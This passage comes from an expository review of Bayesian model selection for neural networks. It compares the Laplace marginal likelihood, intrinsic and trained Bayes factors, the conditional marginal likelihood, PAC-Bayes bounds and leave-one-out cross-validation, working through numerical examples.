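*Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (2023) points out that the analogy holds only for the first pass through the data. After that, the network has already seen every observation, so its training loss no longer measures how well it predicts new ones. The paper's method avoids this problem by keeping a version of the model trained on only part of the data.

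Lotfi and colleagues used a vague normal prior to refute Lyle and colleagues' claim that faster learners always have higher evidence. They also trained six image classifiers on between 250 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 but ranked below it with more data. The Laplace estimate of the evidence correlated positively with the test log probability for small training sets, but negatively for large ones.

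Six networks are a small sample, and the Laplace estimate in this experiment heavily penalised the number of parameters, so the result is a poor guide to whether the exact evidence would have turned negative too. Clare Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), appeared after this criticism and still presents the area under the learning curve as a principled basis for Bayesian model selection. The two positions are compatible because the area includes the first forecasts, so it depends on where a model starts as well as how fast it improves.

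### Twenty-five networks with wider and wider priors

Lotfi and colleagues also repeated the architecture comparison of Immer and colleagues, using 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first gave every weight in every network the same normal prior, and tried several standard deviations, including 0.1, 3.2 and 32. To measure accuracy, they averaged the predictions of 20 draws from the approximate posterior.

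With the narrowest prior, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation between evidence and accuracy turned negative and became steadily more so, though test accuracy itself hardly changed. Someone using the Laplace evidence with a wide prior to choose between networks would have preferred the less accurate ones.

The formula for the estimate suggests why. Ignore the correlations between weights, and write $\lambda$ for the prior's precision (one over its variance) and $h$ for the curvature that the data give to a particular weight. That weight contributes

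$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + h} - \frac{1}{2}\lambda w^{*2}$$

to the log evidence, apart from its effect on the fit. If the data leave the weight undetermined, $h$ is near zero and the first term vanishes. If the data pin it down, so that $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$, a prior ten times wider costs about 2.3 nats.

If the data closely determine 100,000 more weights in a larger network than in a smaller one, widening the prior's standard deviation from 3.2 to 32 lowers the larger network's log marginal likelihood by about 230,000 nats more. On CIFAR-100, that equals the difference in log likelihood between guessing uniformly and predicting all 50,000 training labels with certainty. With a wide enough prior, the estimate therefore ranks networks mostly by how few well-determined weights they have. Larger networks are often more accurate on these data sets, so the estimate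 would correlate negatively with accuracy.

Lotfi and colleagues next tuned the prior by maximising the estimate, as Immer and colleagues had done. This selected narrow priors, and the correlation became positive again. A separate width for each layer gave a higher correlation than a single width for the whole network, as MacKay had found with much smaller networks. With a single width, the correlation was negative among the convolutional networks and positive across all 25 networks only because these included the residual networks.

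The two groups' results are therefore consistent. Immer and colleagues tuned a width for every layer, and the estimate ranked their networks well. But they also wrote that one only needs to choose the model with the higher value, and Lotfi and colleagues showed that this is bad advice for an arbitrary prior. They add that there is no general recipe for how many widths to tune. An analyst who tunes too few could get a negative correlation without knowing it, since finding out requires the test accuracies. (The conditional marginal likelihood, which scores a model only after some of the data have updated its prior, stayed positively correlated with accuracy on the same networks.)

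### Is the evidence or the estimate at fault?

In a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior is also normal. The Laplace approximation is then exact, so the penalty of 2.3 nats for each well-determined parameter belongs to the evidence itself. This is a good reason to expect a network's exact evidence to fall too when its prior widens.

In a network, though, a wider prior might also include more good solutions, as it does in the sine example. The extra peaks would offset some of the penalty, by an unknown amount. If the curvature at the known peak is right, the estimate of the evidence can only be too low, because it omits the other peaks. The amount omitted may differ between architectures, so correcting for it could change their ranking.

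The extra peaks created by reordering hidden units can't explain the reversal. Reordering the 64 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so each solution has $64!$ equivalent copies. These add about 205 nats to the log evidence, which the Laplace approximation misses. But the copies exist at every prior width, so they don't offset the drop in log evidence from widening the prior, and 205 nats is tiny compared with 230,000.

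The 25-network experiment shows that the Laplace evidence, with a fixed and vague prior, is a poor way to choose among networks like these, but it doesn't show whether the exact evidence would be equally poor. Even if it were, the exact evidence might still be a fair test of the priors, since few people believe that a typical weight is around 32.

Better estimates of the evidence could show whether the exact ranking of the 25 networks reverses between two prior widths. One version of annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, gives both upper and lower bounds on the evidence. Bounds for even a few of the networks might be enough. However, Lotfi and colleagues reported that nobody had yet made sampling methods work to estimate the evidence in models with millions of parameters.

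Another possibility is an approximation designed for models that fit their training data perfectly. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, study one called the interpolating information criterion. For linear regression with more coefficients than observations and a normal prior, it is

$$2\log\lVert\theta^*\rVert + \frac{1}{n}\log\det(XX^{\top}) - \log n,$$

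where lower values are better, $X$ contains the $n$ observations' inputs, and $\theta^*$ is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the data exactly. The derivation chooses the prior's width to maximise the approximate evidence, so the analyst can't distort the result by picking a vague one. The formula also has no direct penalty for the number of coefficients. In experiments with polynomials and random waves, its terms helped to distinguish models that predicted well from weaker ones. These were linear models, so the results don't show whether the criterion would rank the 25 networks correctly.

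### Probabilities of functions instead of weights

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, avoid the problem of finding peaks among the weights. They ask how likely a network with random weights is to label every training example correctly. This probability, $P$, is a marginal likelihood too, for a likelihood that equals 1 if all the labels are right and 0 otherwise. For a problem with two classes and $n$ training examples, they prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate $\varepsilon$ of a function drawn from the posterior:

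$$-\ln(1 - \varepsilon) < \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\gamma)}{n - 1}.$$

The bound can fail with probability $\delta$ because of an unlucky training set, and with probability $\gamma$ because of an unlucky draw. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$, the error rate is below 9.7% if $P = e^{-1000}$. If the random network is equally likely to produce every labelling, then $P = 2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing.

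More than 1,000 experiments tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image data sets, with different amounts of training data. The bound followed the actual error well when the data set, sample size or architecture changed, and it even captured differences between two ways of pooling information from neighbouring pixels. It could not capture the effect of a network's width or of the training algorithm.

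In *Position*, an October 2025 position paper, Zhang and Louis compare this bound with measures computed from trained weights and argue that many of those measures are fragile. For a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm, one such measure, from around 0.1 to at least 100,000 but barely changed the test error. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the photographs are much harder to classify. The function-based bound put the three datasets in the right order.

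Louis co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. The bound is stable partly because it ignores the training algorithm, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. They note that counting parameters is also perfectly stable, but is a poor guide to generalisation. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the bound was 14.2% when the actual error was about 3%, so it follows trends better than it predicts the error.

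These results are the best evidence that some form of marginal likelihood tracks generalisation in networks, but Lotfi and colleagues estimated a different quantity. Valle-Pérez and Louis obtain $P$ from a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with the same architecture. The Gaussian process can't represent how a finite network learns new features of the data during training.

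Their quantity $P$ can also be unaffected by the prior's width. If a simple network has no bias terms and its units pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones, multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the output by a positive number. The sign of the output, and so the predicted label, stays the same, so making the prior on all the weights ten times wider has no effect on $P$. The networks in the 25-architecture experiment output probabilities, which do depend on the scale of the weights. The success of the function-based bound therefore doesn't show whether the exact evidence for those networks would have been robust to a wider prior.

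### A correlation may not help to choose a model

Even a measure that correlates with generalisation may be of little use for picking a network. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (September 2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues trained pools of 48 networks on molecular, protein and drug-response data. They ranked the networks using the curvature of the training loss and a new measure based on the size of the units' activations, but did not test the marginal likelihood.

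On most tasks, the activation measure correlated with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and its training loss. But it didn't reliably identify the best network. On a protein task where validation data were a poor guide, combining the measure with the validation loss led to a significantly worse choice of network than using the validation loss alone.

This can happen because the loss on new data is the training loss plus the gap. A network with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 is worse than one with a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, even though its gap is smaller. In an extreme case, selecting networks by the activation measure tended to yield ones in which about 99.8% of the units were inactive. These networks predicted almost the same value for every protein, so they could hardly overfit.

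The evidence should be less vulnerable to this mistake, because it includes the fit to the training data. A network that ignores its inputs would have lower evidence than a candidate that fitted much better without too large an Occam penalty. These experiments also used new data from different sources than the training data, which is a harder problem than the evidence is meant to help with. But a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the evidence will choose a good network either. An analyst can't tell from a rank correlation of 0.69, or even 0.97, across 40 networks how much accuracy they would lose by using the top-ranked network.

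## Scoring a model only after some data have trained its prior

Some people dislike the marginal likelihood's dependence on vague priors, and others want a guide to how well a model will predict future data. Both groups object mostly to the few forecasts a model makes before it has learned anything. One compromise is to update the prior on part of the data and score only the predictions of the rest.

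The 100 observations averaging 0.3 show why this can work. Their marginal likelihood is about 95 times higher under the prior with $s = 1$ than under the prior with $s = 100$. If the first observation is 0.3 and the first ten also average 0.3, the first observation alone contributes a factor of about 69, and the first ten together contribute about 92, while the last ninety contribute only 1.04.

Leaving out the early forecasts also changes the comparison with the null:

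| Observations used for training | Bayes factor for the free mean, $s = 1$ | Bayes factor for the free mean, $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.09 |
| The first | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| The first ten | 18.9 | 18.2 |

Without training, the two priors lead to opposite conclusions. After ten training observations, the results nearly agree, and both favour the free mean more strongly than before because the scores no longer include its poor early forecasts.

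A trained score depends on the prior to the extent that the prior still affects the predictions. In the example of ten observations averaging 0, the evidence favoured the narrow, misplaced prior $N(1, 0.25^2)$ over the very wide $N(0, 100^2)$ by 11 to 1, although the wide one gave better predictions. If the first observation is 0 and the analyst uses it for training, the other nine favour the wide prior by 5.3 to 1.

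### Training samples for improper priors

James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced the best-known version of this idea, the intrinsic Bayes factor, in 1996. They wanted to compare models with improper priors, where the ordinary Bayes factor includes an arbitrary constant. In *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection* (2001), they explain that analysts often begin with a wide variety of models, and that asking experts for a careful prior on every parameter of every model would waste their time. They also reject vague proper priors as a substitute, advising analysts to "never use 'arbitrary' vague proper priors for model selection".

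Their method needs a *minimal training sample*, a set of observations just large enough to turn each improper prior into a proper posterior. For a normal mean with known variance, one observation is enough. If the variance is also unknown, the sample must contain two observations with different values.

In the running example, a flat prior of height $c$ gave a Bayes factor of $22.6c$ for the free mean. The same prior gives any single observation $y_l$ a density of $c$, while the null gives it $N(y_l; 0, 1)$. Dividing the Bayes factor for all the data by the one for the training observation removes the constant:

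$$B_{10}(l) = 22.6\,c \div \frac{c}{N(y_l; 0, 1)} = 22.6 \times N(y_l; 0, 1).$$

This Bayes factor is 8.6 if the training observation is 0.3, but 0.64 if it is 2.3. Berger and Pericchi average over all possible training samples so that the answer doesn't depend on one arbitrary observation. If the 100 observations are spread normally around 0.3 with variance 1, the arithmetic mean of the Bayes factors is about 6.2 and the median is about 7.0. Berger and Pericchi recommend the median to anyone who wants a single default tool.

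With a lot of data, the arithmetic version gives nearly the same answer as an ordinary Bayes factor with a particular proper prior, which Berger and Pericchi call the *intrinsic prior*. For the normal mean, this prior is $N(0, 2)$, and using it directly also gives 6.2. So an analyst who starts with a flat prior and averages in this way has in effect chosen $s = 1.4$. Berger and Pericchi approve of this because they think a default method should correspond to a real Bayes factor with a reasonable prior, and that looking at this prior is the best way to judge the method. But the intrinsic Bayes factor still involves a choice of prior, which it makes automatically by using the spread of a single observation as the scale.

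Averages over training samples can also be inconsistent when there are three or more models. Suppose three training samples give Bayes factors of 1, 2 and 8 for model 2 over model 1, and 8, 2 and 1 for model 3 over model 2. Both medians are 2, and multiplying them gives a Bayes factor of 4 for model 3 over model 1. But the direct Bayes factors for model 3 over model 1 are 8, 4 and 8, with a median of 8. Berger and Pericchi suggest comparing every model with one large model that contains them all, and deriving the other comparisons from those.

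(Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional Bayes factor*, from 1995, avoids splitting the data. It uses a small power of the whole likelihood to train the prior and the remaining power to compare the models. With a power of 1/100, it gives 8.6 in the running example.)

### A training phase for vague priors

Fong and Holmes arrived at a similar score by way of cross-validation. In their identity, the log evidence is the sum of the cross-validation scores $S(p)$ for test sets of every size $p$ from 1 to $n$. They argue that it may be inappropriate to penalise a model for $S(n)$, which depends entirely on how well the analyst specified the prior, especially when the analyst chose a vague prior to limit its influence. Their cumulative score therefore stops the sum early:

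$$S_{\text{trained}} = \sum_{p=1}^{P} S(p), \qquad P < n.$$

This equals the log probability that the trained model gives to $P$ held-out observations jointly, averaged over every way of choosing the other $n - P$ for training. It has the same form as the log of an intrinsic Bayes factor that uses a geometric mean, but the prior can be a proper one that somebody believes, and the training set can be larger than the minimum. The score also works for models with far more parameters than observations, where the original intrinsic Bayes factor doesn't.

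They tested it on their 100 simulated observations from a straight line, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic with three prior variances on the coefficients. Converting their log scores into odds for the true model, the line, over the constant gives:

| Prior variance | Full evidence | Trained on 10 | Trained on 50 | Trained on 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 22 | 6.2 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 13 | 15 | 5.9 | 1.45 |
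| 10,000 | 0.14 | 13 | 5.8 | 1.45 |

Training on ten observations is enough to make the line win with every prior. It also weakens the penalty on the quadratic, which has one unnecessary coefficient. With the widest prior, the full evidence favours the line over the quadratic by about 455 to 1. The odds fall to 3.5 to 1 after training on ten observations and to 1.02 to 1 after training on 90.

The log evidence is the sum of the trained score and the part left out. Fong and Holmes suggest that an analyst may want to report both, using the part left out to evaluate the prior, but they recommend only the trained score for comparing models. This is a sensible way to keep the two tasks separate. In the running example, the prior with $s = 100$ would score 92 times worse than the prior with $s = 1$ on the part left out, but their trained scores would be practically the same.

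Someone testing a theory expressed in a prior would need the first part of the evidence, which comes from the training data. The full evidence could distinguish the two theories of memory that differed only in their priors on the forgetting rate. Once enough training data have placed the rate near 0.05, both theories have almost the same posterior, so a score computed after training can no longer distinguish them.

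### How much data to train on

Fong and Holmes suggest training on 10% or 50% of the data, or on 10 observations per parameter if that is less than 10% of the data. The choice can matter a good deal, and they say it depends on the situation.

For a normal mean with a flat prior and a sample variance of 1, their score has a simple formula. If the analyst trains on a fraction $f$ of the data and averages over all the splits, the log Bayes factor for the free mean over the null is

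$$\frac{1-f}{2}\,(z^2 - 1) - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{f},$$

where $z$ is again the distance of the average from zero in standard errors. The first term is the gain in fit on the held-out data, and the second is the cost of what the model still has to learn. For 100 observations this gives:

| Training observations | Bayes factor when the average is 0.3 | Chance of wrongly choosing the free mean when the true mean is 0 |
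|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 11.6 | 5.9% |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12% |
| 90 | 1.4 | 15% |

Training on more data at first helps the model with the free mean, because its worst forecasts no longer count toward its score. Further training weakens the comparison, because fewer observations are left to score. An analyst can report "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale after training on 10 observations, but not after training on 1 or 50.

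The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to find the true model. The formula depends on the *fraction* of the data used for training, so if the analyst always trains on 10%, the error rate stays near 6% however large the sample gets. With the full evidence, or with a fixed number of training observations, the error rate goes to zero as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations and one parameter, the third of Fong and Holmes's defaults trains on 10 observations, and the error rate falls to about 0.5%.

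Averaging over splits makes the score independent of the order of the data, but it doesn't restore full coherence. In the invented chiropractic trial, training on the first five results favoured the null by 14.44 to 1 or 1.44 to 1, depending on which results came first. Averaging the log scores over all 252 ways to pick five training results gives 1.7 to 1 in every case. But the analyst still can't score two batches of data separately and add up the results, as the full evidence allows. If each batch has its own training phase, the total leaves out more forecasts than a single training phase would. (Fong and Holmes's own uniqueness theorem implies that something like this had to go wrong.)

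The averaging also takes more computation. Fong and Holmes could estimate each score in their regression example from a million random splits because the example has exact formulas. For most models, each split would require refitting the model or reusing parameter draws from a similar split.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues drop the early forecasts for a different reason, which is that these have little to do with how a trained model will predict. Their *conditional marginal likelihood* is the probability of the later data given the earlier data:

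$$\log p(y_{m:n} \mid y_{1:m-1}, M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, M).$$

The conditional marginal likelihood is much easier to estimate for a neural network than the full marginal likelihood, because a draw from the posterior after the first $m - 1$ observations usually fits the remaining data fairly well, while a draw from the prior usually does not. The analyst can therefore average the likelihood of the remaining data over posterior draws, which avoids the Laplace estimate's heavy penalty for each extra weight.

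In the main network experiments, Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training data and fitted a Laplace approximation to its posterior. They used another 5% to rescale the width of the approximation, then scored the remaining 15% using 20 draws from it. For the 25 convolutional and residual networks, the score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width they tried, unlike the full Laplace evidence. Among the six image classifiers, it also correlated positively with test log probability at every training-set size tested, from 250 to 45,000 images.

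The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate but overconfident, so their few mistakes lowered the score a lot. Adjusting the networks' confidence to match their accuracy improved the correlation. A sampling method that doesn't use the Laplace approximation gave similar results, including for the largest networks.

These results are not very surprising, because a score on held-out images ought to correlate with performance on other held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues also tried an ordinary validation score, the log probability that the averaged predictions gave to each held-out image separately, and it correlated positively with test accuracy as well. The experiments therefore show that training the prior fixes the reversal, but not that the conditional marginal likelihood is a better guide than a validation set.

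The two scores differ when parameter draws make different mistakes, as the solutions P and Q did. In a similar example from Lotfi and colleagues, the conditional marginal likelihood of two held-out cases is 0.09, while averaging the predictions for each case separately and multiplying the results gives 0.25. The second number measures the performance someone will get from using the averaged predictions without further updating.

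With many held-out cases, 20 draws also give a poor estimate of the joint probability. The average of 20 probabilities is at least a twentieth of the largest, so its log is within 3 nats of the best draw's log probability, a negligible gap over 7,500 held-out images. The estimate therefore depends, in effect, on only the best draw, whereas the test accuracy comes from averaging all 20.

Training the prior can also tighten the PAC-Bayes bound on future loss, because the analyst can use the posterior from the early data as the prior for the rest. The earlier example had 1,000 observations, a log evidence of −300 and a bound of 1.07. Suppose the first 200 observations accounted for 100 of those 300 nats. Using them only for training lowers the bound to about 0.91, which is still above the loss of 0.69 from always forecasting 50%.

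### Tuning a model with the conditional score

The conditional score may be more useful for tuning a model's settings than for choosing between finished networks. Lotfi and colleagues tested it on *deep kernels*, which pass the inputs through a neural network before a Gaussian process compares them. Analysts commonly train the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues instead maximised the conditional score given 90% of the training data. On standard regression problems with 100 to 700 training points, this gave more accurate predictions when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew.

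They expected this pattern because, when there is little data, the full evidence is most likely to rule out a good setting far from the prior's centre. The conditional score starts from a posterior that has already moved towards that setting.

The results on transfer tasks, where the test data differ from the training data, are more mixed. One task was to estimate the angle of a person's head from a photograph, and the people in the test set were new. Switching to the conditional score reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another, but the standard errors with the conditional score were 0.08 and 0.05, so the differences could be due to chance. In a handwriting task, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with a second, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third. Lotfi and colleagues describe the improvement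 as consistent, which slightly overstates it.

The conditional score doesn't prevent overfitting, as they acknowledge, because an analyst who maximises it is still fitting the settings to the observations it scores. When they used it to tune the length-scale of a Gaussian process, the resulting values were too long, as they had been with the full evidence. It did much better in the experiment where they had set the noise to twice its true level, following the test score closely while the full evidence was misleading.

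In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) answer a 2021 paper by Ober and others, who argued that a very flexible kernel can raise the evidence by making all the data points highly correlated. Ober and colleagues showed that once the analyst picks the best overall scale for the kernel, the term for fit to the data becomes a constant, which seems to leave only the complexity penalty to determine the other settings. Wilson and colleagues point out that the best scale depends on how well the kernel fits, so the fit still influences every other setting. They agree that the evidence can overfit, and recommend the conditional score only as a remedy for underfitting. Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote both this response and the paper that proposed the conditional score.

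### Averaging over the rest of the learning curve

A trained score still adds up the scores of forecasts made at different stages of learning. Kirsch objects that it therefore averages over part of the learning curve, when the user wants to know how the model performs at the end. Kirsch's poster shows trained scores failing on a simple regression task when the model with the better prior is also further from the truth. Kirsch's 2024 review, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, also questions how well the conditional marginal likelihood works in deep learning.

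A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true mean is 0.2 and the variance is 1. One model fixes the mean at 0, so it has no parameters to estimate, but it loses an average of 0.02 nats per observation compared with the true distribution. The other model has a free mean with a flat prior. It includes the true distribution, but after $k$ observations it still loses an average of $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/k)$ nats on the next one. It forecasts better than the fixed model after 25 observations.

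With 40 observations, the free mean is clearly the better choice for prediction, since its expected loss on the next observation is 0.012 nats instead of 0.020. But suppose the analyst trains both models on 4 observations and scores the other 36. The expected total loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{40}{4} = 1.15 \text{ for the free mean, and } 36 \times 0.02 = 0.72 \text{ for the fixed mean,}$$

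so on average the trained score prefers the worse predictor. Training on 20 observations reverses this, with losses of 0.35 and 0.40, but random variation in the data would easily swamp a difference of 0.05 nats.

The objection seems right, and it applies to Fong and Holmes's score as well as to the conditional marginal likelihood. Neither has a split between training and scoring data that is safe for every problem. If the training phase is short, the score still includes forecasts that the user doesn't care about, and if it is long, too few observations remain to compare the models reliably. Lotfi and colleagues found that conditioning on more of the data tended to give better deep kernels, though the results weren't very sensitive to the exact share. Kirsch notes that the difference between the scores disappears as the amount of data grows without limit.

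### Leaving out one observation at a time

The extreme case is to train on all but one observation. Averaging the score for the left-out observation over every choice of that observation gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which comes as close as the data allow to measuring how well the final model will predict.

Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objected to using this method for model selection, on the grounds that it doesn't favour a simple model strongly enough when that model is true. A law without exceptions makes the point clearly. One model says that every trial is a success, and the other gives the success rate a uniform prior. After $n$ successes in a row, the evidence favours the law by $n + 1$ to 1. In leave-one-out, the uniform-prior model gives each held-out success a probability of $n/(n+1)$, so the total score in favour of the law is

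$$n \ln\frac{n+1}{n} < 1.$$

If this is treated as a log Bayes factor, the odds never reach 2.72 to 1. They are 2.70 to 1 after a hundred successes and barely higher after a million, whereas the marginal likelihood gives odds of 101 to 1 and a million to 1 respectively.

*Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* appeared on Gelman's blog in response to Wagenmakers's request for comments on a draft of the paper. It describes the problem as a known limitation that arises when people use leave-one-out in a way that is not recommended, and suggests that the experiments show the method favouring the simpler model *more* than expected. This makes sense if the aim is prediction, because once both models predict the next success almost perfectly, there is little reason to score either one higher. Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman also defended the method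 as a predictive estimate in their published reply.

The simulated 100-sided die in *cross validation vs bayesian model comparison* shows how the two aims differ. When the die was fair, the evidence increasingly favoured the fair model, but cross-validation did not. When half the faces had probability 1/200 and the other half 3/200, both methods chose the model that learns the frequencies. Knowing the true frequencies improves the log score by about 0.13 nats per roll, so by a rough calculation the evidence favours that model by about 1,100 nats after 10,000 rolls, net of what it loses while learning them. The two methods disagree only when the larger model learns to make the same predictions as the smaller one.

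(The cross-validation in the post isn't Bayesian. It estimates each frequency from the other rolls by maximum likelihood, which gives a probability of zero to any face that came up only once. Starting from a uniform prior would avoid this, and wouldn't change the pattern in large samples.)

Even for prediction, though, the models in the example of the law differ more than leave-one-out suggests. After 100 successes, the uniform-prior model gives the next trial a 99% chance of success, and the law gives it 100%. But the uniform-prior model gives only a 50% chance that the next hundred trials will *all* succeed. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a safety device a hundred times, and a score based on one new observation at a time can't show it.
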